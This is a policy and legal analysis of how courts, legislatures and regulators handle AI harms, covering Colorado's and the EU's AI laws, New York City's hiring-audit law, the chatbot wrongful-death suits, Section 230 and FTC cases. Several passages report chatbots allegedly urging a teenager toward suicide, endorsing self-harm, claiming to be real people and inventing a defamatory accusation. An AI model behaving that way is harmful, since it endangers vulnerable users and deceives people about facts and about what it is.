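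Companies can also influence the law that courts make. A company that faces hundreds of similar suits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the rest, so that the published decisions tend to favor it. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of repeat litigants in 1974. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that lawsuits already amount to a privately driven form of AI regulation, because they determine who can seek redress and what counts as a harm. The people who bring those suits are unrepresentative of the people AI affects. Authors with a trade association and good lawyers are more likely to sue than a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her.

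### Aging badly: the hacking law

A statute that is right when legislators pass it can be wrong twenty years later. Agencies are slow to update their rules because each change takes analysis, consultation and preparation for lawsuits. Dickinson therefore prefers open standards such as "reasonable care" to precise rules, at least where technology moves fast. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to settle the details beforehand, while a standard leaves that work to whoever applies it later.

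Relying on general standards instead of specific rules can leave people unsure what the law requires. Dickinson acknowledges that most drivers would rather see a posted speed limit than a ban on "unreasonable" speed. Montana used a reasonableness standard from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague.

His longest warning is about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against breaking into computers. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people had a computer, with spies and sophisticated hackers in mind. It punished unauthorized access to sensitive systems, such as the government's, and "exceeding authorized access" to them. Congress later extended it to practically every machine on the internet and let private parties sue. Then computers became common, and an employee who looked at social media at work against company policy had arguably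 violated the CFAA. Employers used the act in workplace disputes, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a license-plate database for personal reasons, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to see the information and had only misused it.

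This is good evidence that a law about a technology can end up governing conduct nobody had in mind. It is weaker evidence for relying on general language and the courts, because the trouble came from a broad phrase that Congress left judges to interpret. Federal courts disagreed about the phrase for years, and the Supreme Court took 35 years to settle its meaning. A narrower and more technical definition of hacking might have worked better over time.

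The CFAA also complicates the case for existing law because it was a technology-specific statute in 1986 and is now one of the existing laws people propose to apply to AI agents. If Congress had refused to legislate about computers, there would be less existing law to fall back on.

Technology-neutral wording doesn't guarantee that a statute will keep up with new technology either. Congress tried to draft the Copyright Act of 1976 without tying it to particular technologies, but, as Dickinson notes, video recorders and streaming still led to disputes Congress hadn't foreseen.

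### What happens while courts learn

Dickinson wants innovation to go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm, with courts responding to injuries as they occur. He presents this as postponing regulation rather than refusing it. But in the meantime, people build on whatever the law allows.

Copyright is an example. AI companies trained their models on vast numbers of books and images before any court had ruled on whether they could. One case against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ended in a class-action settlement of $1.5 billion. But as an article in Lawfare points out, the judge had found liability only on a narrow theory of piracy, and avoided concluding that training itself violates copyright. The article's author doubts that the Supreme Court will step in unless something forces it to, such as a ruling that threatens the industry's finances. A judge who might have stopped a practice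 when a few laboratories did it may hesitate once a large part of the economy depends on it. (Statutes entrench things too, of course, and Congress rarely gets round to repealing them.)

Judge-made law also varies from state to state, so a company could be liable for its chatbot in one state but not in another. State AI statutes vary too, so this is an argument only for a federal law. It is an important one, because Congress can settle a question for the whole country, while courts might take many years to agree, or never agree.

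### Gary Marcus on liability and regulation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects when people treat AI companies' liability for harm as a reason not to regulate them. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) responds to an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks, another investor, had shared approvingly. Marcus agrees with Lonsdale that companies should be liable, but denies that governments therefore shouldn't regulate them. Commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and he thinks it would not be safe otherwise. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who adds that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, verification and incident reporting alongside liability.

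At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told Marcus that industries usually capture the agencies meant to supervise them, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation could take a decade or more, that the law had gaps, and that nobody was sure whether Section 230 protected AI companies. Hawley was surprised that courts might be slower than Congress. Hawley has since come to support both liability and regulation.

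Hawley's suggestion was itself a new statute, in which Congress would create a federal right to sue over harm from generative AI, a right that no general law provided. Holding AI companies liable is a different position from relying on existing law, and people who confuse the two may be asking for more legislation than they realize.

Marcus is right that liability doesn't rule out regulation, but he goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation for AI. Jake Moffatt used an old tort to get his money back from Air Canada. The aviation comparison shows that an industry can thrive under both kinds of law, but Dickinson could accept that and still say that legislators know too little about AI to write equivalent rules today. The two would then disagree about how much we know, and how bad the accidents will be while we find out. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False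 Dichotomy*, compares the EU's AI Act with the proposed US moratorium and similarly rejects the idea that regulators must choose between safety and innovation.

### Colorado: a law that never started

Three early statutes allow a rougher but more direct test. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions on important matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required annual impact assessments.

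Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed Colorado's AI law and called for revisions before it took effect, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators tried to amend it in 2025 and failed. The state postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to challenge the law. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, both chambers had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original law would have started.

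The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The suit has already suspended enforcement, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

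The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

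Two and a half years after Colorado passed its AI Act, no company has had to comply with it. The state went through the political trouble of passing an early statute but has no evidence about whether it would have reduced discrimination.

Haste explains part of this. The governor wanted the law revised even as he signed it, and the two years that followed suggest the legislature hadn't settled what it wanted. The law's AI-specific form explains less, since its replacement is also AI-specific, or nearly so, covering "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision.

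Lobbying clearly mattered. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about costs, and reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. This doesn't fully fit the claim that special statutes protect incumbents. If the original act would have shut out small rivals, large companies had a reason to keep it. Dickinson could reply that business successfully lobbied to shape the law. But business won lighter duties, and objecting to that is different from objecting to duties that only a very large company can afford.

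### The EU: general-purpose models arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted systems mainly by intended use and put heavy duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A language model that can write a poem or rank job applicants has no single intended use, so it had no obvious place in the scheme.

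Negotiators had to write rules for general-purpose models into the proposed EU AI Act. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and late that year the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for them. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, examined the proposal during the final negotiations, when some experts wanted a moratorium on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The act came into force in August 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

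The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies needed to work out how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

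The general-purpose episode supports Dickinson's argument, since legislators spent two years on a scheme that had no proper place for some of the decade's most important AI products. It also complicates Wang and Barocas's advice to target regulation at use cases and impact, because the draft's focus on uses left out the makers of general models. But legislators noticed the gap and changed the text before adopting it, so the episode is not a good example of ossification.

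The law took more than three years to pass, so it wasn't rushed, although the timetable for the standards was too optimistic. Industry pressure made a delay more attractive, but it didn't make the standards late. The postponement happened mostly because this form of regulation depends on detailed technical guidance. Plenty of ordinary product-safety law also depends on such guidance, and an AI-specific statute doesn't have to.

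### New York City: 18 audits from 391 employers

Of the three, only New York City's Local Law 144 has a compliance record to study. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

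For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit report didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. An outsider can't tell these employers from lawbreakers, which is what the study's title refers to.

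The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that its software isn't covered.

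Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints. The agency checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

The narrow definition and passive enforcement weakened the law most, and critics such as the Center for Democracy & Technology said officials had watered it down. Haste is hard to blame, since the city took well over a year after passing the law to write the rules and start enforcing them. The narrow definition mattered so much because the law was specific to AI. When a duty depends on using a certain kind of tool, an employer can escape it by arguing that its tool falls outside the definition. Employers can't avoid general discrimination law this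 way, because it applies regardless of the technology they use.

Local Law 144 was supposed to solve a real problem with enforcing general discrimination law. A rejected candidate rarely knows that software scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else, so she has little reason to sue and little evidence if she does. Repealing the city's law would leave that problem unsolved.

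## What have courts done with claims over chatbots?

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides, self-harm and violence, relying mostly on product liability, negligence and consumer-protection law. One federal judge let the leading case go ahead in 2025, but the parties settled before trial. The questions that the settlement left open were still unresolved in more than thirty suits against OpenAI in December 2026.

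### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages twelve and up, lets users talk to chatbots that play celebrities, teachers, therapists or fictional characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Over the next months he withdrew to his bedroom, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen whether he could "come home" to her right then. The chatbot urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

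His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so these facts are Garcia's account, which no court ever tested.

Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, including those for strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. She also allowed a claim under Florida's law on deceptive practices, because many of the app's characters insisted they were real people. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, that tort typically requires offensive physical contact, and Garcia was neither the target of the conduct nor present for it.

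The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, and the court refused in July 2025. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers did not disclose the terms.

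### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. One of their claims is that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied in November that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

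Many similar suits followed, and in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them so that one judge could handle their shared issues. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

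One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had mentioned reading about Marcus Aurelius, and his family says ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. They also say it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his case among four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on the same day in October.

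Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court, but a judge refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another suit, in Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025.

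As of early December 2026, none of these suits against OpenAI appears to have produced a verdict, a settlement or a ruling on whether the company could be liable. The April ruling in Lyons's case decided only whether two courts could proceed at once. Conway's order in Garcia is therefore the only detailed answer to most of the disputed questions.

### Is a chatbot a product?

If ChatGPT is a product, a family can bring a strict-liability claim and concentrate on showing that ChatGPT was defective. If it's a service, the family will generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

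Florida follows an old and influential summary of tort law that never defines "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair, so Conway looked at other courts' decisions. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. A mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, for example, could not sue its maker for product liability. Courts disagree about apps. A California state court thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state was willing to treat particular features of social media as products. A Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

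Conway followed the Lyft case. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She did not rule that software in general is a product.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California filings. On December 1, Focal News still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the coordinated cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman says intangible things should never count as products.

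Goldman's rule seems too rigid. The usual rationale for strict liability, that businesses can absorb losses more easily than customers, applies to dangerous apps as much as to dangerous kettles. But it also applies to many services that courts have left to negligence law, so it doesn't settle the matter. Courts may be moving towards the plaintiffs' position. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that a jury has applied product-liability reasoning to the design of an algorithm.

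OpenAI could still be liable if it won this argument, because service providers can be negligent too. Some plaintiffs prefer to call ChatGPT a service. In a suit filed in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, after someone used ChatGPT to run a lawsuit without a lawyer. The parents of a woman with epilepsy make a similar claim about medicine, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

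The law is therefore unclear on whether software is a product, and that uncertainty is fairly expensive for families who don't know what they will have to prove. A legislature could settle the question by adding software to the definition of a product in its general liability law, without writing an AI-specific statute.

### Is the complaint about design or about words?

Courts protect authors and game makers from most claims over the ideas in their work, so families who sue chatbot companies focus on design. Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content from those about design. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The design allegations were that the app did not check ages, had no way to report a problem and did not let users exclude indecent material. Garcia also objected that the app imitated human habits, such as stuttering, saying "uhm" and showing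 three dots as if someone were typing. Conway accepted that words may have done the harm in the end, but said the conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Goldman calls the distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He is wrong about age checks, which work the same way whatever the chatbot says, but right about a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, which exists only in its words. The Habib family's complaint about dark philosophy also concerns words, and it would probably fail against the publisher of a book with the same passages. Ending a conversation when a user mentions suicide falls between these cases, because engineers can add it as a safety feature but it works by reacting to what people write.

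A plaintiff who challenges a product's design often has to show that a safer one was feasible. The National Law Review doubts that this test suits language models, because no programmer chose any particular sentence and developers can't fully explain why a model produced it. That makes the test hard to apply to a single bad answer. It is easier to apply to age checks or crisis warnings, which people choose to include or leave out. Expert evidence in the coordinated cases may show which safeguards OpenAI could have added and at what cost.

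Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller argue for the rights of young male customers. But she said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

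Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, though her ruling is easy to misread as deciding that it isn't. The case then settled, so she never returned to the question.

The judge's critics think chatbot output is obviously speech. Goldman says that stringing words together is the literal definition of speech. The free-speech group FIRE complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the issue only a cursory look, even though the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong.

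The critics are probably right that courts will treat much chatbot output as speech, since people use chatbots largely to read what the chatbots write. That wouldn't end every suit, because courts still hear defamation and fraud cases, which are nearly always about words. It would be harder to decide which claims survive and for which users, and Garcia gives no guidance on that. The same issue has come up in the Florida State case, where the widow argues that free speech does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

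A new AI statute would not avoid this problem, because the First Amendment limits legislatures as well as courts. Goldman argues that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages if the government has no power to require such checks online. That argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites. But a general-purpose chatbot is a different kind of service, and whether the government can require age checks for one is still unsettled.

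### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. In Florida, a defendant can be liable only if it had a duty to prevent the suicide. That duty usually comes from having custody of the person, as a hospital does of a patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son. Conway still found a duty, because anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. She pointed to Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew the risks before they released the app.

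Garcia would still have had to prove causation, meaning that Sewell would probably have lived if the app had been safer or had carried a proper warning. She said she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers, which was enough on the warning issue at the pleading stage. Goldman asks whether she would ever have seen a warning inside an app that only her son used.

Chat logs give these families better evidence than most people have after a suicide, because they record what the chatbot said and when. They can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Sewell had two diagnoses, and his therapist had suspected a different cause. A defense lawyer would say he was already unhappy when he turned to the chatbot, while his mother's lawyer would say the chatbot made him unhappy. Both may be true, and the law doesn't require a defendant to be the only cause.

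OpenAI's defense in Raine depends on calling the boy's behavior misuse, and its strength may depend on how predictable that behavior was. A ladder maker should expect people to stand on the top step, even if it needn't plan for someone using the ladder as a bridge between two roofs. If OpenAI knew that distressed teenagers often got around its safeguards, a court might see Raine's use as the more predictable kind of misuse.

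Causation is even harder to prove when the chatbot user hurts somebody else, because a deliberate crime comes between the chatbot and the injury. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Most of this dispute is about facts, and legislation would not resolve it. A statute could change who has to prove what, for instance by presuming causation when a company has skipped a required safeguard. That would help families but also make companies pay for some deaths they did not cause.

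### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it is hard to identify another provider when ChatGPT writes a new paragraph. Conway's 49-page order doesn't mention Section 230, which the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says "has not played a central role" in the injury suits against AI companies.

Courts have come closer to the question in cases about platforms. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes three from the federal court in Northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it thought the immunity might not extend to advertisements that a platform's AI had enhanced or revised. If a platform can lose its immunity by rewriting someone else's advertisement, a company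 whose model writes the whole text has a weaker case for immunity, though none of the three rulings decides that.

The best argument for immunity is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. In response, a Daily Journal article cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and this doesn't excuse them from libel. The remix argument is also weak when the chatbot makes a false statement that appeared nowhere in the data. Immunity is more plausible when the user supplies the harmful content or deliberately tricks the model into producing it. Reason reports that Goldman has suggested the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators, but no clear precedent exists for that.

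The uncertainty over Section 230 has lasted partly because companies have reasons to avoid a ruling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that OpenAI could have raised Section 230 when a radio host sued it for defamation, but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law, and won. Losing on immunity would have hurt it in every later case. Waiting for courts to clarify the law works badly when the party that could raise a question prefers not to. Congress could settle this one by amending Section 230, but a state legislature could not, because the immunity is federal law.

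### Can families sue the company behind the model?

Garcia sued Google as well as the app's operator. One of the two theories against Google was that it had made a component of the app, like a company that supplies a faulty brake for another company's car. A component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product and this made the product defective.

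The companies' history helped Garcia's claim against Google. Character.AI's founders had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety grounds. They then left to start their own company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing, and in 2024 paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its model and brought the founders back. Judge Conway said that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character.AI used technology Google had already made public. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and infrastructure.

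The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Conway thought Google's research into the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew Character.AI was defective. She distinguished Google's computing services from an ordinary Twitter account, which anyone can open, because Google had tailored them to Character.AI.

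Goldman fears that under this reasoning any company whose model ends up in someone else's product could be strictly liable for the result, and would stop letting outsiders build on its models. The order is narrower than that, because few developers have been so closely involved with the company using their technology. Still, the passage about chips and cloud services is loose enough to worry an ordinary supplier. It also leaves an awkward incentive, in that a company which studies the risks of its own model creates evidence that it knew about them. (A company that never looks may be negligent for not looking, so ignorance isn't safe either.)

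The suits against OpenAI won't do much to clarify who is liable when a small company builds a companion app on a rented model, because OpenAI both developed ChatGPT and runs it. Lior told Axios that the big AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation without liability

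In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. In May 2025 the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, meaning it found no factual dispute that required a jury.

Walters failed to show a false statement of fact. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the ruling, no reasonable person could have taken the output as stating actual facts, given ChatGPT's disclaimers and warnings. Walters also failed to show fault, because OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed that it had been neither negligent nor malicious. He had no losses to recover either, since the journalist hadn't believed the answer and never published it.

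The law worked as intended on these facts, because defamation law protects reputations and Walters's was not harmed. A rule that made OpenAI pay for every false sentence, including those that nobody believed, would be a large change and hard to justify.

The part of Walters about disclaimers is more troubling. An employer might ask a chatbot about a job applicant, believe an invented conviction and hire someone else. If a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes defeats the applicant's defamation claim, she has a real injury and no remedy in defamation, which would look much more like a coverage gap. Other decisions suggest that a court might not go so far. The tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason why a customer should double-check a chatbot, and a German court rejected a similar defense in its 2026 ruling on Google's search summaries. Walters is one trial court's decision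 about a reader who was skeptical of the chatbot's answer, so it shouldn't carry much weight in a case where the reader believed it.

### How long the answers take, and what settlements cost

| Case | Harm | Filed | First reasoned ruling on liability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | May 2023 | June 2023 | May 2025 | OpenAI won |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 | Settled in January 2026 |
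| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | None known | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting | April 2025 | By May 2026 | None known | Pending |
| Habib v. OpenAI | April 2026 | October 2026 | None known | Pending |

Garcia got her ruling seven months after she filed, which is quick for a case with so many new questions. But it came fifteen months after her son's death and decided only that her case could continue. Raine's parents have waited more than fifteen months since filing. Colorado passed its AI Act, which is still unused, five months before Garcia sued. So courts have not been obviously slower than legislators, though they have settled fewer questions than the number of suits might suggest.

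Courts can act much faster when someone asks them to stop a continuing danger. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and told OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. His former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This kind of order depends on someone knowing about the danger in time to ask for it, and Sewell Setzer's parents didn't know what he was doing on the app.

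Coordination should also speed up the litigation, since one ruling by Judge Schulman could guide 33 suits at once. That ruling won't bind the federal judge hearing Lyons's case or the court in Florida, so courts may reach different conclusions.

*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes Conway's rulings as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI harms without new doctrines. The rulings show that a judge can fit a chatbot death into old categories of claim, but not that the claims would have succeeded, because the case ended before anyone had to prove that the app was defective or caused the death. Goldman expected several issues to look different at summary judgment, especially whether Google actually knew of a defect and whether chatbot output is speech, but the settlement left them undecided.

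Conway's order still stands and lawyers cite it often, but no other judge has to follow it. Her reading of Florida's product-liability law is also not final, because she is a federal judge and the Florida Supreme Court has final authority over state law. An appeal could have resolved the First Amendment question for federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) predicted that without federal legislation, rulings in suits like Garcia would decide by default who pays for AI harms. When such suits settle, companies have to guess at the rules from a few early orders.

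Settling also keeps the evidence and the amount paid private. A trial might have revealed what Character.AI knew about its young users and how much an age check would have cost. Other families, and the insurers of other chatbot companies, don't know what the defendants paid. The payment may still have made companies more careful, but outsiders can't tell whether it was large enough to do that.

None of this is a reason for a grieving family to refuse a settlement offer. A trial would have made Sewell's mental health and his parents' decisions public, and a company can go bankrupt before it pays a judgment, leaving the family to seek payment alongside its other creditors. A plaintiff who goes to trial takes these risks for a precedent that benefits the public. The two finished cases also fit Galanter's point that defendants settle the suits they expect to lose. OpenAI took Walters's suit,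 in which nobody had believed the false statement, to judgment, while the companies in Garcia settled before a jury could hear about a child's death. Two cases with different defendants don't prove a pattern, but the coordinated suits may show whether there is one.

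## What have consumer-protection and online-safety authorities done with their current powers?

Authorities have used existing consumer-protection law fairly easily against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. They have had more trouble when AI works as intended but customers use it to hurt other people. The main example is the sexualized images that people made with the chatbot Grok in early 2026, which led the EU to ban a category of AI system.

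### How the FTC tests a practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. A practice is deceptive if:

- it involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead a customer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

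The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies must also be able to back up their claims, so an advertisement can be deceptive simply because nobody tested the product.

Under a test added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

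If a companion chatbot's maker advertises it as safe for twelve-year-olds without having checked, the FTC can bring a deception case and focus on the promise and the evidence behind it. If the maker promises nothing, the FTC probably has to argue unfairness. It must then show that the chatbot is likely to injure people, which raises the same causation problem that families face in court, and weigh that injury against the chatbot's benefits to other users. Under the commission's 1980 unfairness policy, emotional harm alone doesn't usually count as substantial injury, though a risk to health can.

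The FTC can therefore act more easily against a company that makes bold claims about its chatbot than against one that markets an equally dangerous chatbot more cautiously.

### False claims about AI

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases together under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). The best known was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested the service's abilities nor retained any lawyers (PYMNTS, *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets 'Fever Pitch' of AI Scams*). According to the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), DoNotPay also told small businesses that it could check their websites for breaches of the law and save them legal fees. The company agreed to pay $193,000, stop making misleading claims and tell certain subscribers about the case.

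DoNotPay made a factual claim that a reasonable customer could believe, and the claim mattered to customers because people buy legal services expecting them to work. Assessing it did not require anyone to decide how good a robot lawyer ought to be.

The payment was a settlement term rather than a statutory fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the route the commission had used for decades to win money back for customers. Other routes remain, but they are slower or narrower. This gap in remedies affects cases about fake vitamins as much as cases about AI services falsely marketed as lawyers.

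Three of the other targets, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold people online businesses that they claimed AI would help make profitable. These were familiar get-rich schemes with AI added to the sales pitch. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Crackdown Pushes Boundaries of Its Oversight Power* (2024) reported that three companies already faced court orders and that the sweep raised questions about how far the FTC could stretch its powers. The fifth case, against Rytr, made those questions much more pressing.

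### Rytr: one statute, two answers

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose features included writing customer reviews. A user typed in a few words, and the tool produced a detailed review that could include facts the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive shoppers and that offering the feature was itself unfair, but it did not accuse Rytr of lying to its own customers. The commissioners approved the case three to two, and Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling a review-writing service.

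In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. The commission now found that the facts it had alleged did not violate the FTC Act, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. It also found that the order did not benefit consumers and burdened innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for the FTC to review such orders. An FTC official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) said the law doesn't allow the agency to condemn a service merely because someone could misuse it. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was by then the commission's chair.

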